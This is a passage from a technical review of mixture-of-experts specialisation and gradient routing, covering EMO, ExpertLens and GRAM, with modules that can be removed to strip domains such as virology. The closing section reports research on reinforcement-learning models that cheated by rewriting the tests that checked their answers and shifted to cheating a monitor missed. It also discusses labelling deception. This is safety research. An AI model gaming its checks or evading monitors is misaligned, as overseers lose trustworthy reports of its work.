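The disagreement so far has been about the tokens that experts receive. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) also examined what experts add to the output, and argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that many perform narrow tasks. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. Another completes the names of chemicals, and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

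To find such descriptions, they collected the 20 passages in which an expert made the largest single addition to the residual stream. A language model then wrote a one-sentence label from these passages and the words the expert promoted in them. A second model used the label to try to distinguish 10 new passages in which the expert was active from 10 in which other experts were active. Most experts in the 14 layers they examined had F1 scores above 0.8, where 1 means the second model made no mistakes. A label based on an expert's strongest responses may still describe only a small part of what the expert normally does.

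Herbst and colleagues also wrote new sentences to test the labels. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", an expert that completes idioms should be active at the second "the" and raise the score of "room". For each of 30 experts in OLMoE, they used direct logit attribution to rank the expert's contribution among all 64 in its layer. In most cases the expert ranked first or at least in the top eight. In 80% of control sentences, which they had written for other experts, the router did not select the expert.

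These figures are less impressive than they seem. Only eight experts are active for each token in OLMoE, so any active expert that raises the score of the target word is automatically in the top eight. An average expert is inactive for 87.5% of tokens (56/64), so 80% is about what one would expect for unrelated sentences. The test does usefully show that the labels predict when the router will select an expert. Herbst and colleagues describe the test as causal, but they did not remove any experts, so it doesn't show that the model needs the labelled expert to complete the phrase.

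In a more systematic test, Herbst and colleagues compared each expert with the average of its layer. They grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of related tokens, and measured how much each expert's distribution over these clusters differed from the layer's, separately for the tokens the expert received and the tokens it promoted. The score is 0 if the distributions match and 1 if they have nothing in common. In OLMoE's late layers, the scores for promoted tokens rose sharply with depth, and were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues take this as evidence that late experts perform precise tasks and do not cover broad subjects.

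But finer clusters tend to raise this score for any expert. If an expert promotes only "dog" while the layer as a whole promotes "dog" and "cat" equally, the score is 0 when both words are in one cluster and 0.31 when they are in separate clusters. The score's rise with depth at a fixed number of clusters is therefore better evidence of specialisation than the comparison between 10 and 5,000 clusters.

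### Images and languages

Experts specialise more clearly when the inputs are very different from each other. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compares experts' average routing weights on Hebrew and English text. In a Qwen base model, the weights of 56.2% of experts differed between the two languages by more than a small margin, compared with about a quarter of experts in a Nemotron model. This fits the strong selectivity for languages that Armstrong and colleagues found in neurons, although the degree of specialisation by language varies between models.

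In *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied three models that process both images and text. Most experts strongly favoured one or the other. In a test with equal amounts of both, the largest group of image experts in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B received at least 95% of their tokens from images.

They also found more organisation by subject in images than in text. For each token, they looked at the tokens with the most similar activations. Image patches tended to be closer to patches from the same dataset, such as medical scans or satellite pictures, than to patches of the same colour or position. Text tokens grouped more by part of speech than by dataset. If routing follows the hidden state, this would help explain why experts that specialise in a subject are easier to find in images.

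Marsili and colleagues identified these experts without using any examples. They passed each expert's row of the router's matrix through the unembedding, as the logit lens does with activations, and read off the top ten words. An expert counted as medical if the model classified at least nine of the ten as medical. Their method, ExpertLens, selected 2,768 experts for mathematics, 1,103 for medicine and 1,290 for satellite images in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B.

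They then trained the model on each domain in turn, updating only the selected experts and the parts that all tokens use, such as attention. The table compares this with training the whole model and with training the same number of randomly chosen experts.

| Domain | Selected experts | Whole model | Random experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 64.6% | 63.8% | 60.8% |
| Medicine | 53.7% | 53.6% | 52.0% |
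| Satellite images | 51.9% | 51.6% | 51.3% |

The selected experts did best, but this is only moderate evidence that they are specialists. Their advantage was largest in mathematics, where the selection covered nearly half of all the experts. Marsili and colleagues also drew random experts only from those that ExpertLens had rejected, and these did as well as the selected ones on mathematics, though not on the other two domains. The shared parts also mattered a great deal. In a separate comparison, training the router along with the selected experts raised the mathematics score from 52.2% to 63.4%. As with edited facts, a good place to make a change may not be where the model holds the original ability.

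### What counts as a specialist

An expert can be a specialist by one measure and not by another. Suppose an expert closes brackets in mathematical formulas. Most of the tokens it receives come from mathematical text, so a researcher studying routing would classify it as a mathematics expert. The tokens it promotes are all brackets, so a researcher studying its output would label it a bracket expert. With the expert removed, the model might leave brackets open but still solve equations, which would suggest that the model does not need this expert for mathematics.

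Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, reconcile some of the findings about routing. In six models, they found that single experts contain neurons that matter for different domains, but in unequal numbers. Experts with an unusually large share of one domain's neurons also received more of that domain's tokens. Their combined share of routing was 3.7 to 26.0 percentage points higher for their own domain than for other domains, depending on the model. An expert can therefore favour one domain while serving several, and the same model can also have a few experts that are used for almost every domain.

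Removing experts is the most relevant test for anyone who wants to treat them as modules, and a demanding version is to remove most of them. A model with separate experts for each subject should still answer biology questions when only its biology experts remain, but standard models mostly fail to do so.

### Training experts to work in groups

In *EMO*, Ryan Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a model to pass it. They reasoned that the tokens of one document usually belong to the same domain, so during training they required all the tokens in a document to use experts from the same pool. Different documents can have different pools, and no one has to label the documents by subject.

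The router chooses the pool by averaging its probabilities over the document and keeping the d experts with the highest averages. The following example uses a three-token document and four experts, with d = 2 and k = 1.

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| the | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| equation | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
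| Average | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The pool consists of experts 1 and 2. In a standard model, "the" would go to expert 4, which might process "the" in every kind of document. With this pool, the token's probabilities for experts 3 and 4 become zero, and those for experts 1 and 2 are rescaled to 0.10/0.35 = 0.29 and 0.25/0.35 = 0.71. The token goes to expert 2, which has to learn how to process "the" in mathematical text. If a recipe's pool were experts 3 and 4, one of them would learn to process "the" in recipes.

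The method initially conflicted with load balancing, because balancing over a few documents pushes each document's tokens towards many experts. Ryan Wang and colleagues therefore balanced expert use over a much larger set of documents. They also chose d at random for each document. In a shorter training run with d fixed at 32, the model scored 33.6% on MMLU when it could use all its experts, compared with 38.1% when d had varied.

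The main model has 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active for each token. Each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert, and eight experts are active at a time. The researchers trained the model on 1 trillion tokens, followed by a final phase of 50 billion. They also trained a standard model with the same architecture and data.

| Benchmark, with all experts available | Standard model | EMO |
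|---|---|---|
| Average of nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Average of five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO was 0.8 to 1.9 points worse than the standard model on four of the five measures, although Ryan Wang and colleagues say that EMO matches it. The constraint may therefore slightly reduce performance.

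To test smaller sets of experts, they ranked the experts by their average routing probability on a few example questions from each domain, then deleted all but the top ones in each layer. EMO lost about 1 point on average across the domains with 25% of the experts kept, and about 3 with 12.5% kept. The standard model lost about 10 and 15 points respectively. On MMLU, a loss of 15 points would leave it at about 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

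| Experts kept in each layer | EMO on MMLU | EMO on MMLU-Pro | EMO on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 |

When few experts remained, a more elaborate method of choosing them did not restore the standard model's performance, so a poor choice of experts probably doesn't explain the drop. Five examples were enough to choose a good set of experts for EMO, and sometimes one was enough if it included worked answers.

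The two models also route text differently. When the researchers grouped tokens by their routing probabilities, the standard model's groups had descriptions such as "prepositions" and "definite articles", while EMO's included "health, medical & wellness" and "US politics & elections". A language model wrote these descriptions, but a comparison based on human-designed categories gave a consistent result. For most pairs of subjects, the similarity between the experts used was above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO, especially in the later layers.

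The pool rule seems to have the largest effect when it applies throughout training, but introducing it late can still produce much of that effect. Ryan Wang and colleagues also added the rule to the standard model for only the final 50 billion tokens of training. With 32 experts, this version scored 38.8% on MMLU, compared with 41.4% for EMO and roughly 32% for the standard model.

EMO's small sets of experts did less well on miscellaneous questions, which belong to no single domain. In models trained on 130 billion tokens, sets of 32 and 8 experts scored lower on these questions than models of the same size trained from scratch. The researchers left this category out of their averages because it doesn't test the use of experts for a particular domain. They see the lower scores as a sign that the experts have specialised.

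The deletion experiments show that a small set of experts is enough for a domain when the attention layers and the shared expert remain, but they don't show that the set is necessary. Ryan Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could switch off experts for dangerous biomedical knowledge. Supporting that suggestion would require testing the model with those experts removed and the rest kept.

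The sets are also not fully interchangeable. In a preliminary test, the researchers trained a set of 32 experts further and put it back into the full model. The full model improved but did not do as well as the 32 experts on their own.

### Domains chosen in advance

Developers can also choose each expert's specialism before training. Ryan Wang and colleagues describe two earlier methods that do this, FlexOlmo and Branch-Train-MiX. Both divide the training data into domains such as mathematics and biomedicine, train a separate expert on each, and merge the experts into one model. The developer then knows which domain each expert was trained on, whereas EMO's users have to find the relevant experts with example questions.

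The drawback is that someone has to choose the domains and sort the data. A paper on medical statistics could belong to mathematics or biomedicine, and a model with experts for only those two has no obvious place for law. EMO can form a different combination of experts for each document, and a user can look for a suitable set for a subject nobody had in mind during training. Ryan Wang and colleagues also argue that fixed domains limit a model's overall performance, but their main experiments compare EMO only with standard and dense models, so they do not show how much fixed domains limit it.

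Even when each expert is assigned a domain in advance, experts other than the biomedical one may learn some biomedicine if the general training data included it. Gradient routing, which uses labels to decide which parameters each example can update, is a more direct attempt to control where a model learns something.

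## Assigning abilities to modules during training

Pruning starts from a trained model, so the developer has to find the parts responsible for an ability and hope that little else depends on them. With gradient routing, the developer sets some parameters aside before training and uses labels on the data to make a chosen ability develop in them. Deleting those parameters after training should remove the ability.

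### One routed update

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. In ordinary training, the gradient gives how much, and in which direction, to change each parameter to reduce the error on an example. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the example's label. A mask value of 1 leaves a parameter's update unchanged, and a value of 0 blocks it. All the parameters still contribute to the prediction.

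Suppose a model's output is c + m, where c stands for the core parameters and m for a module. The right output on virology examples is 3, and the model starts with c = 1 and m = 0, so its error is 2. If the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.1, one update gives

new c = c + 0.1 × mask_c × error

new m = m + 0.1 × mask_m × error

Ordinary training sets both masks to 1, which gives c = 1.2 and m = 0.2. Routing the example to the module sets mask_c to 0, which gives c = 1 and m = 0.2. If training continues until the error is zero, ordinary updates end at c = 2 and m = 1, so deleting the module leaves an output of 2. Routed updates end at c = 1 and m = 2, so deleting the module returns the output to its starting value of 1.

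### One word in one dimension

Cloud and colleagues tested how narrowly such a label works in a language model with 303 million parameters. In layers 6 to 18, they blocked the gradients to every dimension of the residual stream except the first, but only when the next token was " California".

After training, they looked for the tokens whose unembedding vectors pointed most strongly along that dimension. " California" came first, but the top ten also included " Oregon", " Colorado", " Texas" and " Sacramento", none of which they had routed. Adding a single number to that dimension made the model write about California.

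Part of this spread may arise only because tokens from similar contexts tend to have similar unembedding vectors. In another experiment, which gives broader evidence, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as " virus" and " vaccine", to a small set of neurons in a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting these neurons raised the prediction loss on virology text by 1.69, and by nearly as much with the 20 tokens excluded from the calculation.

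The same deletion raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94, so the damage was not initially specific to virology. A little further training on both kinds of text made it more specific, leaving the loss 0.18 above its original level on virology but only 0.03 above it on web text.

The spread matters because nobody can label everything that teaches an ability. If a developer labels half of the virology texts and filters them out, the model can still learn virology from the other half. If the developer instead routes the labelled half to a module, and what the model learns from the unlabelled half goes there too, deleting the module removes both. The drawback is that a developer who wants to remove knowledge of California may also remove some knowledge of Oregon.

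### How a module can absorb unlabelled examples

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. In the example above, suppose half of the virology examples are labelled and update only m, and the other half update both c and m. The module then receives twice as many updates as the core. Of the total increase of 2, about 1.33 goes to m and 0.67 to c, so deleting the module leaves an output of 1.67. A developer who filtered out the labelled half and trained the core on the rest would still end with c = 3, so filtering would have removed none of the ability.

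Absorption requires the module to take part in predictions on unlabelled text. If the module were switched off, the core would be trained on the full error and learn to make the whole prediction itself. This may explain why Cloud and colleagues saw no absorption in DEMix, an earlier design in which only one domain's expert runs at a time.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much unlabelled data leaks into the core. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, routing Spanish to a small part of the network but leaving 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish part, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%.

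Spanish is an easy case because it differs from English in nearly every token. Shilov and colleagues also found that Spanish examples caused larger relative changes in the Spanish parameters than in the others, as absorption predicts. But the remaining parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size can't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked.

### A core network with removable modules

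In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to several abilities at once. Their method is called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. It adds one small feed-forward network per specialised domain to every feed-forward block of a transformer. If h is the input to the block, its output is

core(h) + m_1 E_1(h) + m_2 E_2(h) + …

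where E_i is the module for domain i, and m_i is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Unlike a mixture-of-experts model, GRAM has no router. The label of each batch of training text decides which modules run and which parameters change. "Core" here also covers everything the modules share, including the attention blocks and embeddings.

| Text in the batch | Parts that run | Parts that update |
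|---|---|---|
| General | Core, plus one random module with probability p_cr | Every part that runs |
| Specialised domain | Core and that domain's module | The module always, the core with probability p_as |
| Unlabelled (in one experiment) | Core and all modules | Core and all modules |

A third setting, p_af, controls how often training draws on each specialised domain. After training, the developer can switch any combination of modules on or off.

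### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report most results as a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model of the same size on all the data, record its loss on each domain as training proceeds, and fit the curve

L(s) = A(s + s_0)^(−α)

where s is the number of training steps. They then find the step at which this baseline reached the same loss as the model they are testing, and divide by the step that corresponds to the baseline's own final loss.

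For example, let A = 8, s_0 = 0 and α = 0.1, and let the baseline train for 10,000 steps. Its final loss is about 3.18. Suppose GRAM without its virology module has a loss of 3.35 on virology. The baseline reached that loss at about step 6,000, so the ratio is about 0.6.

In this example, a ratio of 0.6 corresponds to a loss only 5% higher than the baseline's, because late training steps improve the loss very little. The ratio therefore should not be read as 60% of the ability remaining. Zero is not a realistic target for a removed domain either. A model that was never trained on a virology paper still predicts much of one correctly, because it has learned English and some general science. The useful comparison is with a model trained on data with the domain filtered out.

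### Isolation against performance

Roland and colleagues varied the settings in a model with 26 million parameters, which they trained on two million children's stories. Four of the stories' 48 topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, had their own modules, and the other 44 made up the general text.

Raising p_as from 0 to 1 lets the core learn from more of the specialised stories. The ratio rose from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories and from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics whose modules were on. But it also rose from 0.69 to 0.89 on topics whose modules were off, so the isolation weakened.

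The other probability, p_cr, sets how often a module runs on general stories during training, so that the core learns to work with or without one. At p_cr = 0, the modules never ran on these stories in training, and switching one on lowered the ratio for them from 0.98 to 0.87. For values between 0.4 and 0.8, the ratio was about 0.93 with or without a module. At p_cr = 1, a module always ran, and the ratio for the core on its own fell to 0.79 because the core had come to depend on a module.

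### Results on stories

With p_as = 0.3 and p_cr = 0.5, one GRAM model came close to matching five separately trained models. One of the five was trained only on general stories, and the other four were each trained on general stories plus a single topic. The table gives compute ratios averaged over these five configurations.

| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics |
|---|---|---|---|
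| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Separately filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

LoRA first trains a model on general text, then freezes it and trains a small add-on for each topic. MaxEnt is meant to remove a finished model's knowledge of unwanted topics by training it to give uncertain predictions on them.

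The difference between 0.95 and 0.96 is well within the variation between training runs. LoRA has a lower figure than GRAM on removed topics, but it is also about 0.10 lower on general stories, so the gap mostly reflects a weaker model overall. DEMix did badly because it has no large shared core, so each expert had to learn basic English from its own stories.

The effect is visible in the text the models write. Given the start of a story about a strange whirring noise at dawn, GRAM wrote about a small glowing alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and about tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

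### Specialised domains and larger models

Roland and colleagues next trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens for each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM again performed similarly to the filtered models on general text, retained domains and removed domains. With only the virology module on, its ratio on virology was about 0.98. As they gradually increased the module's output from zero to full strength, performance on virology rose steadily and performance on general text did not change.

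GRAM used the same training compute as one ordinary model, while the five filtered models needed five times as much. A single run with four modules also provides 16 combinations, and virology performance held steady with all four modules on. GRAM shares its compute advantage with LoRA, which produced the same five configurations for the same compute and did about as well, although LoRA's add-ons interfered with one another when the researchers combined them. GRAM needs more memory because its four modules add about 197 million parameters.

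The last experiment covered seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more training text for larger models. The researchers kept the virology module and removed the other three each time. GRAM and LoRA performed similarly to a filtered model at every size, and the ratio on removed domains fell as the models grew. In a post about the paper, Roland and colleagues caution that this trend is relative to a baseline of the same size. The larger models were still better at the removed domains than the smaller ones in absolute terms, and absolute performance matters more if the concern is what a user could do with the model.

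Roland and colleagues did only one training run at each of the two largest sizes. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's ratio on virology also rose above the trend. They attribute this to changing how they combined gradients from different batches without reducing p_af to match. In a test at 200 million parameters, the same change raised GRAM's average ratio on retained domains from 0.75 to 1.11, so these figures depend heavily on this detail of training.

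Alex Cloud is an author of all three papers, so the later results are not independent replications of the first. Roland and colleagues also cite a similar method that Ghosal and colleagues developed at about the same time. This method stores many individual facts in removable parameters, and Ghosal and colleagues tested it at a single model size, so their work supports the general idea but does not test GRAM's results.

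### Whether the removed module contained the ability

GRAM's results support the causal claim that a module is necessary for full performance on its domain. They also suggest that the module is fairly specific to that domain, because general performance survives its removal. The results do not show that the module is sufficient. It only adds to what the core computes, so it may hold little more than corrections to the core's predictions. In a few sentences that Roland and colleagues chose as illustrations, removing a module mostly affected specialised words such as "fission" and left grammar and everyday vocabulary almost unchanged.

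The core also learns directly from the specialised text. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, describes the general-purpose weights as frozen while the model learns from virology. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, however, p_as was 0.5, so the core updated on about half of the virology batches. Because training also drew virology text three times as often as baseline training did, virology updated the core about 1.5 times as often as it updated the baseline model. If the removal still worked, it was probably because the module had already reduced the error the core would have learned from.

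Poor performance after a removal could also mean that the core has the knowledge but depends on the module to use it. Retraining helps to distinguish these cases because a model should recover quickly if it only needs to reconnect knowledge it already has. In the story model, brief retraining restored nearly all of the lost performance when p_as was 1, but much less at the lower values that the researchers recommend. With those values, GRAM resisted relearning about as well as the filtered models did, while retraining mostly reversed MaxEnt's forgetting. The test assumes an attacker with little data, and that amount stayed fixed while the models' own training data grew, which may partly explain why the larger models were more resistant.

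Removing a module can also take away more than the model learned from that domain's data. At p_as = 0, the ratio on removed topics was 0.69, below the 0.78 of models that had never trained on those topics. Some of this gap is general damage, because the ratio on general stories was also lower. The modules may also store some general knowledge, since they run on general stories part of the time.

### What the label leaves in the core

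Each module is defined by a dataset. The virology module was trained on papers from Europe PMC, a library of biomedical research, and the researchers measured the effect of removing it on papers from the same source. The core could learn from the general text, which included educational web pages, some of which presumably discuss viruses. Removing the module therefore removes roughly what the papers add to general knowledge, which may be very different from removing the ability to do something harmful with viruses. The experiments measured prediction loss, not performance on tasks.

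A user could also restore the missing knowledge by supplying it in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as data filtering is. A commenter on Roland and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong asked whether GRAM would still help once models can work out missing knowledge for themselves. Someone argued in reply that it would, because working out the knowledge takes extra computation and because a company that runs the model on its own servers can monitor what users supply.

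Further training can also restore a removed ability. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) analyses a simplified model that loses a learned feature to ablation. The remaining errors are correlated with the missing feature, so the next updates start to rebuild it in the remaining parameters. In the earlier example, deleting the module leaves c = 1 and an error of 2, and any further virology example that updates the core will raise c. A developer who continues training after a removal would therefore need to keep the domain out of the new data or route it again.

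### What separation costs

The drop in general performance varies with the method and the data. When Cloud and colleagues removed stories about forests from a small model, performance on the remaining stories fell in proportion to the amount of text they had routed. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, and estimate that general performance fell as if the model had been trained with 5% to 6% less compute. With GRAM, the drop was small in the 800-million-parameter models, where the specialised domains made up only 1% of the text.

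Subjects related to the removed one are harder to protect. Even when Shilov and colleagues only filtered out biology articles, the model became worse at medicine, chemistry and earth science. No choice of parameters can avoid this if the subjects depend on the same knowledge. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Anthropic says it has not applied GRAM to any of its production models.

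Missing labels change the comparison in GRAM's favour. In models with 400 million parameters and labels on only half of the text, GRAM's ratio on removed domains was 0.60, while filtering and LoRA both reached 0.85. Its ratio on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99 for filtering. The researchers removed the labels at random, so the labelled half was representative of the rest. In practice, a classifier is more likely to miss the texts least like its training examples, and a module would have more trouble absorbing those.

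### Behaviours that have no labels

A virology paper is easy to label because its subject is visible in the text. Deception is harder to label because the same sentence can be honest or deceptive depending on what the speaker believes. A novel about a liar is text about deception, but a model predicting its next word isn't deceiving anyone. Labelling a model's own deceptive answers would require a way to detect them, and the successful ones are the most likely to be missed.

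In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied cheating in models that learned by trial and error. The models could earn rewards by cheating, for instance by rewriting the test that checked their answers, and a monitor recognised only some kinds of cheating.

In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, researchers penalised the cheating that a monitor caught. The model learned to cheat in a way that the monitor missed, and did so on about 26% of problems. The researchers then routed the flagged answers to a removable module instead of penalising them. After they deleted the module, the model almost never cheated in any way.

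This is encouraging, but it may not show that the module absorbed the undetected kinds of cheating. The model could still earn rewards by cheating in the way the monitor recognised, so training put little pressure on it to develop the others, and they did not emerge. In some smaller experiments, undetected cheating occurred throughout training, and deleting the module reduced it too. Ward and colleagues nevertheless describe their evidence for absorption as weak, because the updates separated less clearly between modules than in the work of Shilov and colleagues. They also warn that removal can fail when what the module learns from detected cheating does not carry over to the undetected kind.

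Deception would be harder to assign to a removable module. A monitor would have to catch at least some examples, and those would have to be similar enough to the undetected ones for the same module to handle both. Deceiving someone also requires language, planning and an understanding of what other people believe, all of which a useful model needs in its core. A removable module might capture a tendency to use these abilities deceptively, but deleting it would leave the abilities in place.
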